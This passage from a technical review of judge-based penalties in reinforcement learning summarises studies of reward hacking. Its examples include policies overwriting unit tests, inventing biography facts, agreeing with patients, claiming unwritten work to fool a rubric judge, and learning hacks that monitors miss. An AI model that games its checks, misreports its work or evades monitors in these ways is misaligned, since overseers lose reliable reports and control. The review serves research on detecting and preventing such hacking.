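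The o3 evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. Training on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways, and the graders were mainly programs that check code. But a language-model judge is also a grader, and nothing in the method suggests that policies would ignore one.

### What a hinge would change

None of these studies used a hinge penalty, so we can only infer how far their results apply to one. The main difference is that the hinge has a cap. The table shows how much reward a policy gains, with θ at 3, from a trick that adds one point to a judge's score without improving the answer. The values are before multiplying by λ and the dimension weight.

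| True quality | Plain judge reward | Hinge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |

The cap removes the benefit of raising the judge's score without improving quality only for a policy that already behaves acceptably, while the penalty is meant for policies that don't. The Scale AI researchers catalogued false passes in which a partial answer gets credit for a complete one. Such errors would be especially useful to a policy scoring just below θ.

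The trick also lowers the standard that the penalty enforces. In the earlier clarity example with λ at 0.4, the assistant reaches a clarity of 3 under an accurate judge. If a free trick adds a point, the assistant can score 3 with a true clarity of 2, and it has no reason to go higher. The training record would show a score right at the threshold. Under a plain judge reward, the same trick would leave true clarity at 4 instead of the maximum of 5, which is a much less serious loss.

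The hinge limits how much task reward a policy will give up for a higher judge score. The most the policy can gain by fooling the judge is to avoid the penalty, and if it fools the judge completely, it trains on the task reward alone. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the judge supplied the whole reward, so the policy lost nothing by declining every request. With a hinge penalty, it would lose the task reward by declining. This protection depends on the quality of the task reward, and it would be weak if that reward came from another language model. GRPO can also weaken it, because it cancels λ on prompts where every response earns the same task reward.

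How much the cap helps depends on where the scores start. According to the panel, the Scale AI medical policy with the strong judge met about 29% of its rubric by weight before training and 43% afterwards. With a threshold of 50%, the average answer would have stayed below the threshold for the whole run, so the policy would have had nearly the same incentive to keep adding material. A separate hinge on conciseness might have helped more, although this approach only works for qualities the designer thinks to list. The untrained model's conciseness rating was 5.7 out of 7, so a threshold of 4 would have penalized it little at first, but the penalty would have grown as the rating fell towards 2.8.

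The stock controller is a poor guide to these problems because it only sets two numbers, whereas a language model writes everything its judge reads, including any account of its own work. The problems can also develop late. Self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, and the reference scores in Liu and colleagues' study rose sharply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so three short cycles would probably have missed both.

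The cap also does nothing about a policy that has learned to seek high scores from its grader. Such a policy would meet the minimum when its input suggested it would be judged, and might not otherwise. The stock controller couldn't do this because none of its inputs shows whether the penalty is active, but a prompt to a language model often contains clues about whether it comes from a test or a real user.

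## Penalising flagged behaviour during training

In the rubric experiments, the judge supplied the whole reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, November 2026) describes a setup closer to the hinge design, in which the policy earned a task reward and a judge, called a *monitor*, reduced that reward whenever it detected reward hacking. The study draws on 670 training runs.

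### Three tasks with a loophole

The policy was always Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained with GRPO. Wong and colleagues built three tasks in which it learns to hack.

- In coding, a solution earns 3 for passing every test and 0.5 for compiling. The loophole lets the policy replace the tests with its own, so a wrong solution can also earn 3.5.
- In medical chat, a patient's question ends by suggesting a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. An answer that matches a doctor's reference earns 1, and a wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5. The policy learns to agree.
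- In biography writing, the reward combines the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, the number of claims and the quality of the writing, with double weight on the number of claims. The policy learns to invent facts.

In the last two tasks, hacking is easier to learn than the best strategy but earns less reward. A correct diagnosis earns twice as much as agreement with a wrong one, and true details would earn more than invented ones.

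The researchers ran every condition with ten random seeds because chance affects whether hacking occurs in a run. Without a monitor, every run on the standard coding problems ended in hacking, but only 60% did on an easier set.

### Setting the monitors' thresholds

Some runs used an *activation probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. Others used a language-model judge, which scored each response from 0 (a genuine attempt) to 10 (entirely aimed at manipulating the evaluation). Higher scores are therefore worse, the reverse of the stock study. The judge's prompt described the evaluation in general terms without naming the loophole.

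Wong and colleagues used the false-alarm method to set the judges' thresholds, aiming to flag 5% of honest responses. The calibration data also included responses from models that had already learned to hack. The table shows how the judges did on such responses before training.

| Task and judge | Threshold | Hacks caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Qwen3 235B | 3 | 67% | 3.5% | 86% |
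| Coding, GLM 5.1 | 4 | 67% | 4.2% | 85% |
| Coding, Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 87% | 4.7% | 92% |
| Coding, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10 | 84% | 11.1% | 87% |
| Medical chat, Qwen3 235B | 7 | 14% | 3.2% | 65% |
| Biography, Qwen3 235B | 10 | 29% | 25.4% | 58% |

The coding thresholds range from 1 to 10, so the midpoint of the scale would not have suited any of these judges. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its top score to 11% of honest responses, so it could not meet the 5% target. In biography writing, the judge flagged honest responses almost as often as hacks.

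Calibrating a threshold on unrelated material can also make it very inaccurate. The main coding probe was trained on general examples of deception, and a threshold meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave 40% on coding responses.

### Most coding runs still hacked

The simplest intervention subtracted 3, the value of a correct solution, from the reward of every flagged response. In most coding runs with this penalty, the model still learned to hack.

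A judge's accuracy before training was again a poor predictor of how well it would work. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 have nearly identical figures in the table, but policies trained with GLM 5.1, the more capable model, hacked less and solved 19.4% of the test problems after training, compared with 12.7% for Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

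The judge's accuracy also fell during training, by 43% in the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge. On the same responses, the accuracy of three other judges not used in those runs fell by 30% to 34%. This fits a finding included in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that together they provide about as much information as two independent judges.

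Training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor penalises. The monitor can become less reliable even in a run without visible hacking. In one such run, the share of known hacks detected by the probe used as the monitor fell from 89% to 48%.

### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that knew the true status of each response but made random errors at a fixed rate. These did as well as real monitors of similar accuracy, or better. The explanation lies in the expected rewards. With a penalty of 3, a hack earns 3.5 if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. A monitor that catches 90% of hacks leaves them with an average reward of

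0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A policy that honestly solves a quarter of its problems averages

0.25 × 3.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 1.25

Honest work gets a higher average reward than hacking, so training discourages hacking even though one hack in ten gets through. The policy can't raise hacking's average reward of 0.8 by hacking differently, because the misses are random and don't depend on what it writes. But a real judge misses some kinds of hack more often than others. If the policy shifts towards a kind that the judge catches only half the time, the average rises to 2.0 and hacking is again rewarded more than honest work.

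The same arithmetic gives a general condition. Let q be the share of problems the policy solves honestly, c the share of hacks the monitor catches, f its rate of false alarms, and w the penalty as a multiple of the reward for a correct solution. Honest work averages 0.5 + 3q − 3wf and hacking averages 3.5 − 3wc, so honest work pays better when

w(c − f) > 1 − q

The policy starts out solving about 20% of the standard coding problems, so the right-hand side of the condition is 0.8. With w at 1, Kimi K2.5 just meets it, at 0.82. Qwen3 235B reaches only 0.64, so hacking would get more reward than honest work from the start, before the policy had adapted to the judge. GLM 5.1 also falls short, at 0.63, but it did better in training, so the condition clearly leaves something out. For one thing, it doesn't account for GRPO comparing responses to the same prompt. On a problem the policy never solves,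 an honest attempt gets a reward of 0.5, and hacking gets more than that even under the 90% monitor.

The condition helps to explain why easier problems reduced hacking. On the easiest of three training sets, where the policy initially solved 49% of problems, the right-hand side drops to 0.51, and all four coding judges meet the condition. Hacking was less common in runs on this set, with or without a monitor, and began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training barely changed the results, so the easier problems reduced hacking rather than just delaying it.

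Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in a more controlled setting in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small language models on arithmetic and planted errors in an otherwise exact checker. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and so did systematic rejection of correct answers. Even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

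Undeserved credit did more damage. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. "Certainly" appeared at the start of otherwise normal solutions, but responses containing "python" imitated program output instead of doing the calculation, so rewarding them reinforced bad arithmetic.

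A checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. A checker that accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one made accuracy level off too early. A checker that accepted them on only one side made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results.

Under a judge penalty, a response gets undeserved credit if the judge misses a fault, and is wrongly rejected if the judge raises a false alarm. These results therefore suggest that systematic misses are the greater danger, and that a trainer who has to choose should set θ high enough to catch more faults, even if this causes some false alarms. Even random errors can be harmful. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, one model still scored 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors, but another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

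### Proportional penalties, yes/no penalties and dropped responses

Wong and colleagues compared a yes/no penalty, a proportional penalty that grows with the monitor's score, and *screening*, which drops flagged responses so that the policy learns nothing from them. When the monitor is a judge, the proportional penalty is half the maximum at the threshold and increases linearly with the score both below and above it. The table uses a threshold of 3 and a maximum penalty of 3, and adds a hinge with the same threshold and maximum.

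| Judge's score | Proportional | Yes/no | Screening | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Kept | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | Kept | 0 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 3 | Dropped | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 3 | Dropped | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | Dropped | 3 |

The proportional penalty most resembles a hinge because it grows as the score gets worse. Unlike a hinge, it also applies to scores on the acceptable side of the threshold.

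The proportional penalty gives the policy the most information about the monitor's scores, and screening gives it the least. More information generally meant fewer hacking runs but a greater risk that the policy would learn to evade the monitor. Screening brought no benefit with judges. With probes it reduced that risk, although the policy still hacked in some runs.

Screening failed in four of ten runs even when the researchers used the true labels. They counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its own solution was wrong. Responses that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the data with full reward, so the habit of replacing tests spread. A judge penalty could fail in the same way if its rubric describes only the harmful result and not the habit that leads to it.

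A penalty based on true labels looks more promising. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic task in which a program can tell exactly which responses are hacks. A fixed penalty on those responses cut hacking on a separate coding benchmark from 38% to 15%, while true performance kept improving.

### How strong the penalty should be

Wong and colleagues set the coding penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for a correct solution. At 0.5, even a perfect monitor fails the condition above, because 0.5 is less than 0.8. A detected hack would still earn 2.0, as much as a policy that honestly solved half the problems would earn on average. This is consistent with the experiments, in which light or infrequent penalties didn't suppress hacking at all. Across the runs, hacking was less common when the penalty was larger relative to the rest of the reward in the first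 20 steps (a correlation of −0.65).

Too strong a penalty caused a different failure. With the proportional penalty at double weight, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. By then the typical deduction was about as large as the reward for a correct solution, so the monitor's score mattered more than solving the problem. A few worthless responses with low monitor scores earned more reward than other wrong answers, and training reinforced them. In one of these runs, nearly everything the probe flagged was honest. Collapse was otherwise rare, with 12 cases in all 670 runs.

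A hinge penalty of the same strength would probably cause fewer collapses, because it deducts nothing from responses on the acceptable side of the threshold θ. That protection would disappear if θ were so strict that most responses were penalised.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, tested something much closer to a hinge on a similar coding task. They scored each response by how strongly the model's activations matched a pattern associated with taking shortcuts. Their reward was

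r' = r − α · max(0, z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the score exceeds the average for its group of responses. They compared this with a penalty from a language-model judge and with a version that multiplies the reward by 1 − α · σ(z) whenever z is positive, where σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The table gives the share of responses that hacked after training, with α at 2 for both activation-based methods.

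| Method | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Hinge on the activation score | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Judge penalty | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Multiplied version | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The hinge did worst of the three, but the penalties differed in strength as well as form. At the same α, a hack that earns 3.5 and has a z of 1 is left with 1.5 under the hinge and −1.6 under the multiplied version, whose deduction is about two and a half times as large. Raising α may not improve the hinge, because its accuracy fell when α went from 2 to 5. Wu and Tang attribute the fall to subtraction, which takes as much from a response with a low reward as from a successful hack, so a large α increasingly hurts honest attempts.

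The threshold here is also the group's own average, so some responses lose reward even when the whole group is honest, and hacks that score below average keep their full reward even when the whole group is hacking. A fixed θ avoids both problems, so these results are weak evidence against the usual hinge.

### Improved designs in medical chat and biography writing

Wong and colleagues then applied what they had learned from the coding task to the other two tasks. They lowered the thresholds to catch more hacks, replaced some hard prompts with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. With probes, they switched from penalties to screening. The last column compares the improved design with training without a monitor.

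| Task and monitor | Effect of the simple design | Change in hacking rate, improved design |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biography, probe | None | −9 points |
| Biography, judge | None | −86.2 points |

In medical chat, both improved designs reduced hacking to the level of a policy trained without the loophole. The judge had no effect on performance, and the probe lowered it by 1.2 points. The probe's small drop is surprising because its new threshold, which raised the share of hacks caught from 18% to 75%, also raised false alarms from 10% to 48%, so nearly half of the honest responses were dropped.

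In biography writing, training without a monitor cut the share of supported claims from 0.23 to 0.11 and raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96. Training with a penalty from the improved judge stopped the wholesale invention of facts, giving 0.32 for supported claims and 0.40 for detail. A policy trained with equal weights on accuracy and detail reached 0.49 for supported claims, so the penalty recovered only a little over half of the accuracy lost to the loophole.

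The probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged in biography training, compared with 68% on the calibration data. Easier prompts and screening slightly weakened the probe here, although both had helped in medical chat. Most of the judge's improvement came from the lower threshold and the more capable model.

### One small model and known loopholes

All of Wong and colleagues' results come from one 4-billion-parameter model with its reasoning mode switched off. They expect that larger models may behave in more sophisticated ways and that probes for them may be harder to train. Running ten seeds shows how much results vary by chance in this model, but not whether another model would respond the same way.

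The researchers also knew each loophole in advance and used labelled examples of the hack from earlier runs to set the thresholds. Someone training against an unknown hack would have no such examples. For a dimension such as risk calibration, a program could not label the responses, so people would have to grade them before anyone could estimate how many faults a judge misses.

An earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), covered only coding and medical chat and called these interventions "a viable path toward controlling reward hacking". The November paper concludes more cautiously that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance, although the improved judge in medical chat seems to have come very close.

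## Safeguards and what tests of them found

With a hinge penalty, errors in the judge's scores carry over to the policy. The simplest safeguard is to use several judges. In the stock study, Al Ridhawi and colleagues averaged three judges' scores, then repeated the three training cycles with each judge alone.

| Training judge | One-day error | Directional accuracy | Sharpe ratio | Spread of scores |
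|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.55% | 74% | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.56% | 74% | 1.53 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.58% | 73% | 1.46 | 0.46 |
| Average of all three | 0.54% | 74% | 1.61 | 0.29 |

The error before the cycles was 0.61%, so each judge improved the forecasts on its own.

Averaging cut the spread of the scores by 29% to 37% but made little difference to the forecasts. With GPT 5.4 or Claude 4.6 Opus alone, the error was 0.01 or 0.02 percentage points higher, no more than its standard error. With Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, the error was 0.04 points higher, but the researchers report just one result per judge.

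Averaging also removes only the errors that judges make independently. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Gupta and Joshi's survey put nine leading judges at about two, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. Three judges with that correlation are worth 1.6. The survey didn't cover market logs, so this is only a rough guide. If a policy finds a trick that all three judges accept, the average goes up and there is no disagreement to reveal the problem.

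### Using the lowest score

Researchers had already encountered this problem with reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five small reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance, which lowers the reward when the models disagree. In one version of the experiment, they mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They used a much larger reward model as a stand-in for true quality, as Gao and colleagues had done.

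With the mislabelled data, the policy chose the best of up to 12,500 responses. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 75%. Choosing by the average eventually reduced true quality, but the other two rules did not. Under reinforcement learning, those two rules only lessened the decline, but adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which clearly reduced performance.

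The table applies the three rules to a hinge with θ = 3. The last column subtracts half the variance because that multiple worked best for Coste and colleagues when choosing among responses.

| Judges' scores | Shortfall, average | Shortfall, lowest score | Shortfall, average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the true quality is 2, taking the lowest of the three judges' scores catches a trick that inflates only two of them, but no rule for combining the scores catches a trick that inflates all three.

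Using the lowest score also causes more false alarms than using the average. For work exactly at the threshold, scored by three judges with independent errors of standard deviation σ, the expected shortfall is 0.23σ with the average and 0.89σ with the lowest score. A trainer who switches to the lowest score should therefore also lower the threshold θ.

### Penalties written during training

Adding judges doesn't help with faults that the rubric never mentions. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested a way to find such faults while training is under way. Their method, Dynalize, comes from the health company Sword Health. The main reward is the score r_RM from an ordinary preference reward model, and the full reward is

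r = r_RM − λ · (number of active penalties that the judge finds in the response)

with λ at 0.5. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses and their scores. It looks for bad habits in responses that scored above their group's average, since those are the ones that training reinforces. It can add one new penalty at a time, and only for a habit that appears in answers to at least two prompts. Another check discards duplicates. A smaller judge then looks for the habit in every new response, and the penalty lapses once no sampled response triggers it.

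These penalties are yes/no verdicts, not hinges, so a mild case costs as much as an extreme one.

The coefficient is unusually easy to interpret here. One penalty cancels a lead of 0.5, and under the Bradley–Terry model a response with that lead should win 62% of comparisons. Baldo and colleagues also leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have obscured this interpretation.

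One model was trained as a counsellor and another as a story writer, for 200 steps each. MindEval scores simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and the creative-writing benchmark scores stories from 0 to 100.

| Benchmark | Training | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| MindEval | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
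| Creative writing | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's scores ended higher while the benchmark scores fell. By the end, about 60% of that counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

About half of the MindEval gain in the last 50 steps came from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which rates how natural and unformulaic the replies are. That score was 1.14 points higher with Dynalize, while clinical accuracy was only 0.19 higher. This is expected because the penalties mostly target verbal habits, but it makes the result narrower than the overall score suggests.

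GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also graded both benchmarks, which could have favoured Dynalize. Two other models regraded the counselling conversations and found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points in the last 50 steps, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's grading. The researchers report no such check for the stories and no repeated training runs.

The duplicate check also missed some overlap. Five of the 20 counselling penalties describe unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or a technique works. A reply that gives such explanations could lose 2.5 points if all five penalties were active at once.

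Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 comparisons in which the worse response showed one of the discovered habits. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and a policy trained on it learned to exploit it through mostly different habits. A corrected rubric could fail in the same way, which is a reason to keep looking for new faults during training. Dynalize can't prevent the first occurrences of a habit, because it can act only after the habit appears in the sampled responses.

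### Hiding some of the criteria

A rubric can also become harder to exploit if some of its criteria are randomly left out during training. Yang, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI tested this idea in *Rubric Dropout* (August 2026), leaving out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. All responses to the same prompt were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards were still comparable.

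GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, it and a stronger reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy on a separate benchmark. With the full rubric, the reference judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, and the gap between the two judges grew from 29 to 44 points.

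The table gives average reference scores between steps 400 and 600. The last column gives the full-rubric run's best score at any checkpoint.

| Policy and subject | Full rubric | 30% hidden | 50% hidden | Full rubric, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 31.2% |
| 8B, science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% | 67.5% |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
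| 4B, science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% | 63.2% |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% | 50.3% |

Hiding criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. The largest science policy lost 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. With half hidden, the average gap between the judges shrank from 37.2 to 29.5 points in science, but only from 40.3 to 38.4 in medicine.

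In every row, the full-rubric run's best checkpoint beat the later average of both dropout runs. Comparing a best result with an average favours the full-rubric run, but the science differences are 10 points or more. Stopping that run at its best checkpoint would have helped more than dropout did. Dynalize did better than dropout here, because its average over the last 50 steps beat even the best checkpoint of ordinary training.

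The medical gains may also be mostly chance. Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with half the criteria hidden, and the second run scored 23.1%, no better than the full rubric's 23.2%. Every other setting in the table had only one run. The science gains are harder to explain as chance because they are larger.

Similar criteria weaken the method. If two criteria reward nearly the same thing and each is hidden half the time, both are hidden only about a quarter of the time, so the policy still usually earns the reward. *Block Dropout* hides similar criteria as a group. It raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, although the 2.8 comes from a comparison with the weak repeat run. Hiding too many criteria lowered the score. With 60% of the medical criteria hidden, the 8B policy scored 27.7%, slightly less than with the full rubric.

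If this were applied to a hinge and each dimension were absent half the time, its average penalty would halve, and a λ of 0.15 would act like 0.075. To compensate, the trainer would have to divide λ by the share of time that a dimension is present. The approach also seems less suited to a short list of dimensions. The medical rubrics averaged about 30 criteria, so half the criteria still covered most of what mattered, but half of the stock study's six dimensions might leave out risk entirely.

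### Making the judge quote its evidence

A judge may give credit for content that isn't there. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from training small models at Meta on science questions. One model first learned to imitate answers that a teacher model had written to maximise a rubric score, then trained on rubric rewards from another model, Qwen3-32B. When a prompt asked for a physics derivation, the judge gave full marks to a reply stating that the model had presented the derivation, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that it met the rubric criteria.

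After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for claims of this kind. The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with stricter instructions not to reward such claims and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. They then removed credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

| Grading | Average score of all answers |
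|---|---|
| Original | 0.830 |
| Stricter prompt | 0.422 |
| Stricter prompt and checks on the quotations | 0.404 |

The stricter prompt caused nearly all of the drop, and the checks accounted for about 4% of it. Because the prompt combined the warning with the requirement to quote, the test can't show which mattered more.

The original scores had also stopped distinguishing between many answers. In 41.2% of the groups, all eight answers had full credit, so the policy could learn nothing from the rubric in those groups.

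Another model barely developed the habit. It had started by learning from the teacher's word-by-word probabilities on the model's own answers instead of copying the teacher's answers. The keyword search flagged 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. This is encouraging for the training method, but it provides little evidence about how often the stricter prompt rejects good work, because so few of these answers were graded with that prompt.

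Wang and colleagues used the stricter prompts to regrade and evaluate answers, not as the training reward. A policy trained against a judge that must quote might learn to write sentences that look good when quoted. Quotations also suit some criteria better than others. For example, no single passage can show that a whole answer is concise.

With a hinge, it makes most sense to require judges to give evidence for scores at or above θ, because those scores remove the penalty. Requiring it only for low scores would reduce false alarms but not undeserved passes. The judges in the stock study already had to cite the log for every score, and a short program could check whether the cited numbers were in the log.

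### Using the verdict to route updates

All these methods let the judge's verdict change the reward. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead use the verdict to choose which part of the model learns from a response. They freeze the original model and add two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to discard.

A response that the monitor doesn't flag trains both sets. A flagged response trains only the discard set, at double strength. After training, the researchers delete the discard set, and ideally the bad behaviour disappears with it. Flagged responses still earn their full reward, so hiding bad behaviour doesn't increase the policy's reward. Dropping flagged responses from training doesn't change the reward either, but then the only cheating the policy can learn from is the cheating the monitor missed.

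The main test used an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy returns both its solution and the program that checks it. The policy could cheat in three ways, and the monitor recognised only one, which was replacing the check with one that always passes. Ordinary reward penalties eliminated that method, but the policy learned to delete a rule from the check instead, in about 26% of its responses. The monitor would have detected no cheating by this policy. Changing the size of the penalty made no real difference.

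With routing, the final policy cheated in 1.6% of responses, down from 4.7% before training. On a version of the puzzle that made cheating impossible, its success rate rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. When the researchers trained both sets on every response and still deleted one at the end, the policy cheated in about 22% of cases, so the routing, rather than the deletion alone, kept cheating low.

Ward and colleagues suggest that the policy never learned the other tricks because it could earn the same reward from the detectable one. Before the deletion, it used that trick in up to 38% of responses. Relying on the detectable trick can also make the method fail. In one sorting task, a small policy learned to cheat every time and never practised sorting. Reward penalties did slightly better there because they made honest sorting worth trying. In a small addition task, changing which words the monitor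 could recognise left the routed policy cheating about 60% of the time.

The monitors were simple programs, and Ward and colleagues deliberately picked tasks where penalties fail, so the results don't show how routing works with a language-model judge or how often it is needed. A much simpler method did as well as routing when only half of the prompts allowed cheating. The method is to tell the model during training to cheat, or that cheating is acceptable, and to remove the instruction afterwards.

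Routing does little to correct a fault the policy already has, so it isn't a direct replacement for a hinge penalty. It could keep the stock controller from developing more faults, but the retained part would receive no penalty for the old ones. A trainer could combine the methods, using a hinge where the judge is reliable and routing where the judge misses certain kinds of fault.

### Monitoring a hinge penalty

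None of these studies tested a complete monitoring routine for a hinge. The following procedure combines what they measured with some inference.

One safeguard is to plant faults in good examples before training and check that the score for the affected dimension falls below θ. Al Ridhawi and colleagues did this with large faults. The suggestion to test small faults too is an inference from how the threshold works, since a score that starts well above θ may stay above it after a small fault and bring no penalty. If the policy writes text, the test should also include answers that only claim to meet the rubric, because the judge in the study by Wang and colleagues gave such answers full marks. The results should show, for each dimension, how many faulty examples and how many sound ones score below θ.

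One safeguard during training is to have a stronger reference judge from another company grade the policy's responses to prompts outside its training set. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps, with a reference judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge. At that price, grading one step's worth of responses at each check would roughly double the total cost of judging. The warning sign is a training judge's score that rises while the reference judge's score falls. A constant gap between the judges may only mean that one is stricter.

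Another safeguard is to track an outcome that no language model decides. A second judge isn't enough, because the policy at Meta that learned to decline requests also fooled its reference judge. The stock study used forecast errors as this outcome, and in the experiments by Ward and colleagues, a separate test program exposed the cheating that the monitor missed. A counselling model might need regular ratings from clinicians, which are slower and more expensive but worth getting at a few checkpoints.

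One safeguard is to log each hinge separately, recording the share of responses that score below θ and how far below θ those responses fall on average. Baldo and colleagues kept a similar record of how often each of their penalties applied. The most common habits became less frequent but persisted, while less common ones disappeared within a few steps. The interpretations below are inferences about what the same kind of record would mean for a hinge.

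| Share of responses below θ | Reference score on that dimension | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The policy is improving |
| Falls | Stays flat or falls | The policy is learning to please the judge |
| Stays high | Stays flat | λw_d is too small, θ is out of reach, or training needs longer |
| Near zero from the start | Low | The judge is too lenient, or θ is too low |

Trainers should write down a stopping rule before training starts. The evidence for having one is strong, since every full-rubric run by Yang and colleagues had a checkpoint that was better than the run's later average. The details are a matter of judgment, but one reasonable rule is to stop when the reference score has stayed below its best for three checks in a row while the training score has risen, or when the real outcome worsens by more than an agreed margin. The trainer then goes back to the checkpoint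 with the best reference score. With checks every 20 steps, this rule could have ended the 8B medical run as early as step 300 instead of step 600. For a policy that can read its rubric, the self-internalization gap is an extra signal that takes less compute.

Choosing the stopping rule in advance matters because a rising training score can tempt the trainer to continue. Choosing the best of 30 checkpoints favours those that scored well by luck, so the final evaluation should use prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint. If the penalty applies only in short cycles, as in the stock study, the trainer can check the rule after each cycle and stop if the judge's scores rose but the forecasts did not improve.
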